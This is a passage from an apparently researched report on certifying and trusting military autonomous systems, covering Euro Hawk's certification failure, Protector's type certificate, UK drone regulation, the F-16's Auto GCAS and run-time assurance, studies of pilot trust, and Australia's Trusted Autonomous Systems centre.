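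Euro Hawk had some physical shortcomings that no document could have made up for. Germany later considered buying the MQ-4C Triton, and the Bundestag's *Entwicklung, Erprobung und Beschaffung von Drohnen des Typs MQ-4C Triton* repeats the defence ministry's list of that aircraft's improvements over Euro Hawk: lightning protection, de-icing, protection against hail and birds, a stronger wing and better software.

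Euro Hawk also had no system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. A pilot on board is expected to watch for traffic through the window as a last defence against collision, which a pilot on the ground cannot do. Euro Hawk would have cruised well above the airliners, so the risk lay mainly in the climb and the descent. Controllers can clear a block of sky for those phases, which is tolerable for one prototype on a test programme. It would be much more awkward for a fleet that has to take off at short notice, or divert to an unfamiliar airfield with a failing engine.

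The Euro Hawk prototype flew on a provisional permit, but Germany lacked the evidence, and some of the equipment, to fly a fleet of them routinely. This does not mean that anyone had shown the aircraft to be dangerous.

Officials had known about the problem for some time. A German delegation told a conference in Montreal that the project was mature enough for "conditional entry into European airspace", DefenceTalk reported. Three months later Thomas Kossendey, a junior defence minister, wrote to parliament that tests would have to settle whether buying the aircraft was justified, given the trouble with approval. In June 2013 Bettina Hagedorn, a Social Democrat, submitted a question that dated the ministry's knowledge to the end of 2011, printed in the Bundestag's *Fragen gemäß Nummer 15 der Richtlinien für die Fragestunde* (2013). According to Spatz, the people who launched the project had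 already accepted that they might end up with one working aircraft and no affordable way to certify the rest.

The Bundestag's defence committee became a committee of inquiry in June, with about two months to examine matters ranging from contracts and technology to what the government had told parliament (Bundestag 2013). Angelika Bauch, an auditor, testified that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011, according to Shephard's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*. Shephard's *De Maiziere defends Euro Hawk position* reported that de Maizière said nobody had told him how serious the problems were, though he admitted receiving written information about certification. Both statements can be true, since a minister could read that certification was proving difficult without learning that it might end the project. In an FDP-Bundestagsfraktion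 (2013) statement, Spatz insisted that the minister had told the truth throughout. The statement also blamed the Social Democrats and Greens, who were in government when the project began. The committee reported on 2 September, with a federal election due that month, and recommended ways to prevent a repetition.

The companies told the inquiry that the money had not been wasted, according to sUAS News' *Euro Hawk surveillance drone panel hears Northrup Grumman and EADS-Cassidian* (2013). This was partly true, because the sensor could in principle move to another aircraft. For a while the ministry planned to continue testing it on the stored prototype, which by then needed its permit renewed and its condition reassessed. According to the Bundestag's *Vorbereitung neuer Testflüge mit der Spionagedrohne Euro Hawk*, the operating company needed a licence, and the manufacturers had to change software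 and hardware and produce hazard analyses, for which they quoted €32.7 million. This work would have prepared the aircraft for test flights but would not have given it a type certificate.

Germany was more careful with Triton. It paid the US Navy to compare American and German certification rules before committing to buy, and the Navy shared its certification basis. Germany still dropped Triton in 2020, then ordered three crewed business jets, called Pegasus, to collect signals intelligence instead. It plans to bring them into service in 2027.

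### Protector's approvals

General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper drone, began work on the MQ-9B, whose British version is Protector, in January 2014, partly to obtain a military type certificate. According to General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), the company started from the Reaper and designed the new aircraft to meet the second edition of STANAG 4671. It added protection against lightning, fire and ice, and developed the flight-critical software and electronics to DO-178C and the companion hardware standard.

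The company built three aircraft for flight tests, fired simulated birds and hail at the structure, and loaded a complete airframe to its design limits. It also ran a fatigue test in which machines repeatedly bent an airframe, as gusts and landings would, to represent 120,000 flight hours, three times the planned life of 40,000. If one airframe lasts three lifetimes, engineers can be fairly confident that a somewhat weaker one will last a single lifetime. The test shows nothing about software, and its hours are not equivalent to the failure-free hours in Butler and Finelli's calculation. The evidence came to more than 140,000 pages in total.

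General Atomics says that developing an aircraft to NATO's standard took 11 years and more than $500 million. That sum is not directly comparable with Germany's estimate, which was for certification, but it is substantial even beside it. Designing for certification was still expensive, but it let the company pay for the strong wing once, before production, and spread the cost over customers that include Belgium, Canada, Japan and India. Germany faced the cost of certification alone and late in its programme, for an aircraft it did not control.

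Even so, the certificate came later than planned. Protector first flew in Britain in November 2023, and the Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that it expected the certificate, and access to controlled civil airspace, in 2024. The MAA issued the certificate on 29 April 2025, allowing Protector to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. Until then it had to stay in restricted airspace, as The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) reported. On 12 May a Protector flew from its base at RAF Waddington to RAF Marham, showing that it could divert to another airfield, according to Shephard's *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*.

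The ministry's reference to *controlled* airspace matters because air traffic controllers there keep aircraft apart by radar and instruction, so a pilot who cannot look outside is at less of a disadvantage. Permission to fly over a town depends mostly on the aircraft being unlikely to crash, but flying among other aircraft also requires knowing where they are. When General Atomics announced the certificate, the features it listed addressed the risk of a crash.

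Weapons needed a further approval. General Atomics finished qualification tests of the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile in southern California on 18 June 2026. The company's *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026) states that the tests met all the requirements for certifying safe carriage and release. Protector had already carried Paveway IV. In *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing*, Greet (2026) points to official photographs published in June that show an aircraft carrying one of the bombs on operations. He suggests that the ministry may have authorised it early as an urgent operational requirement because the Reaper had retired. If he is right, the armed forces accepted some risk before they had the full evidence, which is legitimate if whoever made the decision understood that risk.

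By November 2026 the RAF had received nine of the 16 Protectors it had ordered and expected the last in 2027, according to Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*.

### Asking for evidence in proportion to the danger

The MAA sorts uncrewed aircraft by the harm they could do and asks for less evidence for those that could do less, since spending $500 million to certify a quadcopter would make no sense. In *Drone Regulations* (Dransfield), a Royal Navy captain at the authority describes how it stopped applying the rules for crewed aircraft early on and wrote separate ones, partly because an uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to protect. It can still endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft.

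A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on an aircraft's size and where it flies. If an aircraft has *r* catastrophic failures per flight hour, its wreckage sweeps *A* square kilometres, and *D* people live on each square kilometre below, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is about *r* × *A* × *D*. This pessimistically assumes that everyone in the area is outdoors and dies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an authority will tolerate one death in ten million flight hours, a large aircraft sweeps 2,000 square metres and a small drone 5, and the city has 5,000 people per square kilometre and the farmland 50.

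| Aircraft and place | People in the crash area | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, city | 10 | 1 in 100 million hours |
| Large aircraft, farmland | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Small drone, city | 0.025 | 1 in 250,000 hours |
| Small drone, farmland | 0.00025 | 1 in 2,500 hours |

Testers could support the last figure with about 7,500 failure-free hours, using the rule that *n* such hours give an upper bound of 3/*n* on the hourly failure rate. A busy fleet of small drones might fly that in a few months. Testers would need 300 million hours for the large aircraft over the city, so its maker has to rely on evidence about the design. An operator who can't afford to produce that evidence may still be able to fly over a less populated area.

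British rules make this kind of trade. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1604 Issue 4* includes one set of conditions for drones under 25 kilograms that fly out of the pilot's sight. These drones may go up to 2,000 metres from the pilot, at any speed, but not over areas of high population density. Keeping them close and within the maker's height guidelines also reduces the chance of meeting another aircraft, a danger the calculation leaves out. The rules place larger aircraft in a Certified category because such aircraft threaten life much as crewed aircraft do.

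Commodore Neil Mathieson, the MAA's head of regulation and certification, told a London conference in October 2026 that whether an aircraft needs certifying depends on a combination of its size, speed, complexity and task. Evacuating casualties, or carrying any person, puts it firmly among the regulated types. He said that only one of the roughly 180 uncrewed systems in the British inventory, Protector, holds a certificate (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*).

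### Do British rules slow drones down?

Army drone users had complained about the MAA well before that conference. *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, argues that safety bureaucracy is crippling the Army's ability to train and produces demoralising paperwork. Its particular concern is that drone pilots lose their skill quickly without regular practice. A rule that delays a training flight by a month may therefore also leave the pilot less skilled.

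The complaint concerns the lighter rules on registration, approvals and who may fly where. Type certification cannot be the cause if about 179 of the 180 systems do without it. Some of the lighter rules are changing. The Military Aviation Authority's *NPA 25 11* proposes a scheme for civilian firms that fly light military drones, including companies with no background in aviation. A firm would need a sponsor and a named manager accountable for safety. The authority presents this as proportionate to the risk, though a small company used to releasing a new version every week may see it as extra paperwork.

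Mathieson told critics that the MAA had not yet met a case in which it could find no "route to yes", and he invited companies to keep testing it. Dransfield likewise argues that the authority must act quickly to meet the needs that the war in Ukraine has exposed, while keeping its regulation balanced. But an authority can eventually approve every application and still be slow. Its refusals don't include companies that run out of money halfway through, or that never apply because they have heard how long the process takes. Neither side has produced the useful figures, which are the time from application to approval for each category and the number of applicants who gave up.

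The industry representative who questioned Mathieson described an autonomous aircraft carrying 400 kilograms and asked how anyone could guarantee the latches holding the load unless engineers had developed the software to something like DO-178C. Mathieson agreed. He said large uncrewed aircraft in shared airspace might have to meet the same standard as crewed ones, because nobody taking off from Heathrow wants to hit something that he has not certified properly. He saw no current demand for such aircraft from the armed forces. Another panellist expected that demand at the start of 2027, noting that the uncrewed jets now meant to accompany fighters weigh eight or nine tonnes. If the panellist is right, British firms that have built small drones under light rules will soon face the sort of requirements that General Atomics spent 11 years working to meet.

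Meanwhile, the government has been reconsidering the rules. In February 2026 it published the Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), a call for evidence about defence regulation that starts with uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its motives include the prime minister's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25% and the Defence Industrial Strategy's aim of a system "as permissive and simple as possible". The call has closed, but the ministry does not appear to have published any conclusions by the end of November 2026. That month Martin (2026), in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, was still asking whether infighting at the ministry was holding up progress.

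The review should treat small and large uncrewed aircraft separately. The table above suggests that much of the paperwork for a small drone over a training area could be dropped with little danger to anyone. That does not apply to a nine-tonne jet over a city, where removing a requirement may only postpone the expense, as it did for Germany.

### What an airworthy aircraft can still get wrong

Protector's type certificate, like any airworthiness certificate, does not cover tactics. The weapons tests covered only whether the aircraft can carry a bomb safely under its wing and release it cleanly. The crew and their commanders decide whether to release the bomb, and at what target.

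General Atomics rigidly separated the aircraft's mission software from its flight-critical software, so engineers can improve a sensor display without revisiting the certification evidence for the flight controls.

The separation gets harder to maintain when mission software starts choosing the route. If a future program were allowed to turn the aircraft towards a suspicious boat, the flight software would have to treat each of its commands as possibly wrong and reject any that led into a hillside or across an airliner's path. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that existing aviation standards would not cover a program that had learned its behaviour from data. Even if engineers solved these problems, the certificate would establish only that the aircraft could reach the boat safely. JSP 936, the British policy on military AI, deals separately with who may approve such a system.

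## The F-16's automatic ground-collision system: a machine override that pilots had to accept

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, overrides a pilot whose commands would fly the aircraft into the ground. It pulls the aircraft away and then gives control back. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014, after about three decades of research. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, describes the "fierce resistance" pilots had shown to a system that might save their lives.

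Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, focused on a target, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems mostly sounded warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

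In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his F-16 then fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice told him to pull up, and his instructor, flying nearby, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third shout, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

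### Finding the last safe moment

Auto GCAS always recovers the aircraft the same way, by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if that recovery began immediately. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path touches the buffer. The software then starts the recovery and returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

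Simple geometry shows how much height this takes if an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) towards level ground. In a 5-g pull, the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, leaving 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to bend the flight path upwards. An aircraft with speed *v* and turning acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius *r* = *v*²/*a*, which here is about 1,590 metres. Levelling off from a dive at angle *θ* takes *r*(1 − cos *θ*) of height, or about 213 metres at 30 degrees.

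The pull starts after a delay, because the aircraft may first have to roll upright and the elevators take time to act. In a 30-degree dive at this speed the aircraft loses 125 metres of height per second, so a one-second delay raises the minimum height needed to recover with a 5-g pull to about 338 metres.

Steeper and faster dives need far more room:

| Dive | Height lost in the pull-up | Lost in a one-second delay | Lowest height for recovery | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
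|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees, 250 m/s | 213 m | 125 m | 338 m | 526 m |
| 30 degrees, 350 m/s | 418 m | 175 m | 593 m | 856 m |
| 60 degrees, 250 m/s | 796 m | 217 m | 1,013 m | 1,338 m |

A fixed trigger height would therefore work badly. Set at 1,013 metres, it would barely save the aircraft in the 60-degree dive, but in the slower 30-degree dive it would take control 5.4 seconds earlier than necessary. Earlier collision-avoidance efforts had used height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS engineers used the time remaining before even the best recovery would fail.

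The last column of the table comes from flight tests that measured when pilots would pull up. Hobbs and colleagues report that in a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and recovered when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. Engineers concluded from the results that an aware pilot would already have acted by the time 1.5 seconds remained. An automatic recovery after that point should therefore interrupt only a pilot who does not know the ground is coming. The software does not have to detect whether the pilot is conscious, because it can treat the failure to pull up as evidence that the pilot is unaware of the danger.

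The 1.5 seconds also has to cover every error in the prediction. In the 30-degree dive, it provides a height margin of about 188 metres. If the aircraft could reach only 3 g of net turning acceleration, perhaps because of damage, the pull-up would take 285 metres instead of 213 and use more than a third of that margin. Errors in the map or the measured altitude also reduce the margin.

### Why preventing collisions came third

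The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because an F-16 is rarely about to crash and the software therefore has far more opportunities to intervene wrongly than rightly. A sudden 5-g pull while the aircraft is connected to a tanker could kill both crews.

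The detailed requirements follow from this order. To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must also let the pilot interrupt a recovery. To avoid impeding the pilot, it must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off. The system also has two levels of protection, one with smaller buffers for flying low.

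A false activation can reduce protection on later flights, because pilots may stop using the system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious version prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots into switching it off on a third of their flights. It would prevent about 65% of collisions overall. A version that waited longer and prevented only 90%, but that nobody switched off, would save more lives. The difference might be even larger in practice, because pilots would be most tempted to switch off the cautious version for low flying, where they need it most.

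The Air Force had strong evidence that the automatic recovery worked. Air Combat Command reports that testing up to 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 fly-ups, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. The same tests are much weaker evidence about false alarms, which depend on ordinary flying. Even if none of the 103 flights had a false fly-up, they would show only that false fly-ups occur on fewer than about one flight in 34, and a squadron would find that rate intolerable.

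Several writers also cite a figure of 98%, sometimes calling it the system's "reliability". The figure is the designers' estimate of the share of past ground collisions that Auto GCAS could have prevented, and it assumes that pilots will keep flying as they did before.

### The same design with an untrusted computer

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, because part of the safety check happens while the system is operating. A primary controller, which nobody has to prove safe, flies the aircraft. On the F-16 this is the pilot, but it could be a neural network, such as the AI agents that have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state. A backup controller performs a simple, verified action, such as the roll and pull. A switching rule determines whether the primary controller's command or the backup's reaches the controls.

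The arrangement depends on a distinction between states that are acceptable now and states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, calls the smaller set the recovery region; Hobbs and colleagues call it the safe set. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can save it. In the simplified F-16 geometry, an aircraft at height *h* with a delay of *t* seconds is in the safe set if

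*h* ≥ *vt* sin *θ* + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *θ*).

At 300 metres in the 30-degree dive the aircraft is still flying, but it is outside the safe set, which ends at 338 metres.

Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts where the aircraft would be after obeying it for one short interval and checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. An aircraft that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, as long as the predictions are right.

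This argument holds whether the primary controller is excellent, faulty or random. That makes run-time assurance attractive for software that changes too often for any one version to build up many test hours. Engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, which have not changed.

The Boeing 777 has a related design, in which the main controller handles a wide range of conditions efficiently and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits. Other systems adjust the command rather than replace it. At the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that runs code sent in by outside users, software finds the collision-free command closest to the user's. The robots mostly do what the user intended, and staff do not have to check every program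 by hand.

Even the backup may not need to be simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each recovery the backup proposes instead of relying on advance proof of the backup. If the backup fails to find a new safe recovery, the system follows the last one that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, the checks prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

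### Where a monitor cannot help

Auto GCAS needs accurate data on the aircraft's position and orientation. If the navigation system wrongly reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, the automatic recovery would roll it over and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs, for example for plausibility, and stays inactive when it finds a fault. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected. Plausible errors are harder to deal with, such as a map that shows bare hillside where a new mast stands.

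The checking software can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original form of this architecture protects only against faults in the complex controller. The backup and the switching software must both run correctly in every control cycle. If the computer running them crashes, the guarantee no longer holds, even if engineers have proved the logic correct.

Sometimes no safe action is available. A ground robot can usually stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft with enough height can circle. But an F-16 that is too low and slow cannot pull 5 g, so its monitor would have no safe action to switch to. Safe actions can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. A modular system might deal with the ground first and cross the boundary while climbing. Engineers could write one integrated system that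 looks for a path avoiding both, but it would cost more and take longer.

A more basic limit is that someone must be able to define the harm as a boundary in quantities the system can measure. This is possible for a rule to stay above the terrain, or for the drone's two-kilometre limit from a neighbouring country. A rule against shooting down friendly aircraft would work only if the monitor could identify which aircraft are friendly, and the Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado lacked that information. A monitor could keep an armed drone inside its patrol area, but it could not use the same kind of rule to distinguish a smuggler's boat from a fisherman's.

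Run-time assurance is also a poor choice where engineers could verify the main controller itself, since the extra hardware and software can fail or give attackers another way in. A proof that holds for every possible controller does not show whether pilots will leave the system on, or whether they will fly more dangerously because they have it.

### What pilots said about it

Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University, Northridge studied these questions before most squadrons had the system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) report on the same 15 experimental test pilots, so they are not independent evidence. The pilots were aged 28 to 65, and all had flown with Auto GCAS. They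 answered an online questionnaire and then gave interviews, which the researchers searched for common themes.

Pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They said it did not act sooner than they would have themselves, which was the purpose of the 1.5-second limit. They also valued its performance in tests and its manoeuvre, which was familiar because pilots train to roll level and pull. Most said they would accept a high degree of automation, in which the computer does the whole job and reports to the human afterwards.

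Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability, both when they first encountered it and at the time of the study. A diagonal line marked trust that matched capability. The 11 pilots who completed the task tended to start below the line and finish close to it, but still slightly below. The researchers took this as a sign of calibrated trust with some healthy scepticism. However, the pilots plotted capability as they perceived it, so a pilot who badly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would have appeared on the line. The finding shows that the pilots' trust came close to matching their beliefs about the system, but not that it matched the system's actual trustworthiness.

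Three of the 15 pilots said Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. Such pilots might overtrust the system by using a real safety margin to take more risk, whereas the Patriot crews overtrusted a computer's classification. If many pilots took more risk, the system would prevent fewer deaths than the 98% estimate implies, even if every recovery worked.

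The pilots disagreed about a display that could make this worse. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear on the pilot's head-up display as a collision becomes possible, and meet when 1.5 seconds remain. They show that a recovery is coming and let the pilot pull up first, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can fly. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew, which would provide better evidence than pilots' opinions.

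There were also signs of undertrust. Several pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Some had heard after a crash that the system did not work, but the aircraft that crashed did not have it. Koltai and colleagues also found that some decision-makers believed good pilots do not fly into the ground, which had made the programme harder to fund.

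Fifteen test pilots are a poor sample of a whole air force, and these pilots had helped to develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more favourable. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) extended the research to operational squadrons, with interviews of F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. In the survey, trust was associated with characteristics of the pilots, what they had learned about the system, and their situation. Air Force Research Laboratory slides hosted by the National Academies give a total sample of about 500 F-16 pilots for 2015 to 2018. This sample is much broader, but interviews and surveys record only what pilots say. Data on how often they switch the system off, and how low they fly with it on, would test whether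 their trust leads to sensible use.

### Counting the aircraft and pilots saved

A programme manager told Air Force Magazine that the system had saved two pilots within four months of the first installations. The first pilot was in a steep strafing attack, and the system began the recovery a split second before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

Lockheed Martin gives the highest published total, on an undated page that credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.

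The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin also disagree about what counts as a save. The Safety Center credits the system with three more on the F-22, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The F-22 version uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. In one disputed case, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, a disoriented pilot heard the system's alert and recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center called this a save because he probably would not have noticed the descent otherwise. Lockheed Martin states that its total includes only F-16s. If so, adding all three F-22 saves would bring it to 16 pilots and 15 aircraft.

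Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the software, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when he was awake. Even the clear cases do not give a success rate, which also requires counting the fitted aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Still, a dozen recovered aircraft are unusually direct evidence that a military safety system works, and pilots can watch the Arizona recovery on video.

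### When the human overrides the machine

The roles are reversed on an optionally piloted aircraft, where software flies and a pilot on board or on the ground can take over. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examined about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023 for a small two-seat aeroplane. Its autonomy software, from the Canadian company Ribbit, could taxi, take off, cruise and land.

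Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they needed to leave the software in control. In this model, a pilot takes over when trust falls below that threshold.

The threshold rose during take-off, when a pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software, and was highest on landing. During cruise, trust grew slowly as the software held its course more precisely than the test pilot could. In some tests, the aircraft rocked back and forth at increasing rates so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying the aircraft themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

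That reluctance resembles the F-16 pilots' dislike of unexpected fly-ups. In both aircraft, pilots were most sensitive to abrupt movements they had not commanded, and a switch that returned control to them made the automation easier to accept. But turning off Auto GCAS removes an F-16 pilot's last defence against hitting the ground, whereas disengaging experimental software puts a trained safety pilot back in control.

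The evidence from the optionally piloted aircraft is much thinner than that for Auto GCAS. Only five people took part, they had run the flights themselves, and several employees of the company that made the software co-wrote the paper. The participants rated their trust afterwards, partly by looking at when the pilot had disengaged the software and where his hands had been. Because the ratings were based partly on the disengagements, they cannot explain why he disengaged it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were not designed to study trust, and plan others that will be.

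Taxiing shows the problem most clearly. The risk was low and the software worked as intended, but pilots sometimes took over because it taxied too slowly. Wang and colleagues model this as impatience raising the trust threshold above the pilot's actual trust. A simpler explanation is that the pilot trusted the software completely and wanted to get to the runway.

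## Australia's symposia and its Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, 2016 to 2026

When Australian defence scientists began studying trust in autonomous systems, their armed forces had few autonomous machines to try, if any, and much of the early work took place at meetings. After a first invitational symposium in July 2015, the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, held another on trusted autonomous systems from 9 to 11 May 2016, titled "Surviving the Unpredicted". Over the next decade Australia added a national research centre, a set of tools for companies seeking approval, and many more symposia.

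### Uncertainty as the obstacle

Alex Zelinsky, then Chief Defence Scientist, opened his talk with examples of machines that already worked. Port Botany in Sydney had run its container handling automatically since April 2015, and the mining company Rio Tinto had automated trucks and a driverless train. Australian ScanEagle drones had flown 6,200 missions totalling 32,000 hours in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2012. In *Welcome*, the slides for the talk, Zelinsky classed all of these as automation and asked where the autonomous systems in defence operations were.

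He answered that military environments are complex and contested, and that the consequences of errors there are too serious to leave to automation. More automation of the same kind would not change the result. He concluded that uncertainty "remains a fundamental limitation" on using autonomous machines in core defence operations. A port operator can fence the yard and stop the cranes when something unexpected happens, but nobody can do that on a battlefield, where an enemy is also trying to cause unexpected events.

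Zelinsky gave three examples. Organisers called off a Hyundai competition for autonomous cars in 2014 because of bad weather. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, everything was grey, presumably with dust, so a machine that relied on colour would have failed. The third, Euro Hawk, fits his argument less well, because missing documents and equipment did more than unforeseen conditions to prevent its certification.

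Even if the ScanEagles had flown all 32,000 hours without a dangerous failure, their record would be very weak evidence about a drone that chose its own route.

### What the speakers proposed

The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Invitational Symposium on Trusted Autonomous Systems* had four themes. "Autonomy resilience" concerned machines that keep working when events don't go to plan. "Machine cognition" covered learning and reasoning. "Embodied intelligence" covered physical machines, with talks on radar sensing, robot swarms, jam-resistant radio networks and an underwater surveillance vehicle. "Trusted human-synthetic partnerships" covered people and machines working in teams.

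Toby Murray, of the University of Melbourne and the research organisation Data61, gave the talk on verification. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. He had led the team that first proved that a general-purpose operating system kernel, seL4, could enforce the confidentiality of data. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the others may do. On the patrol drone, such a kernel could stop a compromised camera program from reading the encryption keys for the radio link.

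If its assumptions about the hardware hold, a proof like this covers every input, which no number of test hours can do. But it covers only the property someone has written down. The drone's kernel could keep all data confidential while the route planner, running correctly on that kernel, chose a hopeless route in fog.

Another speaker, David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on goal reasoning, which makes testing harder because the software can drop one goal and adopt another when circumstances change. A drone sent to count boats might find one capsized and circle it instead. This behaviour would help a machine survive events nobody predicted, but a tester whose specification covers only counting boats cannot check it. The fixed prohibitions that Fasano and Silva later proposed would help testers a little, because a ban on going within two kilometres of a border can apply whatever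 the drone's goal.

Glen Smith, a research psychologist who led the partnerships theme, called in his slides for a certification process "that satisfies humans" for "synauts", his word for the machines in a team (Smith, 2016). He wanted designers to build trust into the machines through social rules and through mutual mental models, which would let people and machines predict each other. He also wanted people to need little retraining to work in mixed teams.

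Predictability is a sensible design goal, and the F-16 pilots valued it in Auto GCAS. But satisfying people is a poor test of a certificate, because it measures their trust, which the machine may not deserve. Patriot's developers and users were satisfied to the point of what an Army board called blind faith. A process that satisfied people because it had caught bad machines would be better, but Smith's wording does not distinguish it from one that merely satisfied them.

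The US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research was funding work on this problem. The programme listed the American speaker as Ben Knott, who led the office's research on how people establish, maintain and repair trust in other people and machines. Smith's slides name his colleague Peter Friedland instead. The office signed a research funding agreement with the Australians in the month of the symposium. The Defence Science and Technology Group listed the agreement and the symposium side by side among its partnering highlights, but did not say that one led to the other.

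### From Tyche to a research centre

The symposium's four theme leaders also worked on Tyche, a research programme that aimed to put Australia among the world's top five countries in the science of trusted autonomous systems within seven years. Zelinsky's slides gave no measure for this ranking. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Program Tyche Biennial Report* covers the financial years 2015/16 and 2016/17. Tyche's projects on human-machine teams included one with the US Air Force and another on legal questions that Smith described as going beyond Article 36, the treaty rule that requires states to review new weapons.

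Zelinsky also announced plans for a cooperative research centre, an organisation through which companies, universities and government run joint projects. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defence industry, made much the same case for it as Zelinsky had. He said in GovTech Review's *Trusted autonomous systems developed for Defence* that robots in factories and mines worked well in controlled environments but did not suit the uncertain situations of defence.

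The centre's first members were BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the weapons company DefendTex and the Department of Defence. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* put the funding at A$50 million over seven years. The Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) gives A$55 million, including sales tax, and a shorter term, from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. Defence awarded the grant without a competition.

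The centre, usually called TAS, formally opened on 22 May 2018 at a robotics conference in Brisbane. According to ADBR (2018), it started with one project each at sea, in the air and on land, led by Thales Australia, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. It later worked with about a dozen universities, the Queensland government and many small firms.

Glen Schafer, the centre's chief executive, told the Australian defence news site Defence Connect that it had delivered 23 projects and two "common-good activities" by about 2024. In one project, Thales worked on swarms of underwater vehicles that could clear mines ahead of a landing. BAE Systems developed software that lets several uncrewed ground vehicles carry out a mission together, and other teams built an airship and put autonomous equipment on a former patrol boat. Consunet wrote software that allocates radio frequencies in crowded or jammed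 conditions, and this software is now going into a large air defence project. The centre also produced Athena AI, a targeting aid that has won military purchase orders.

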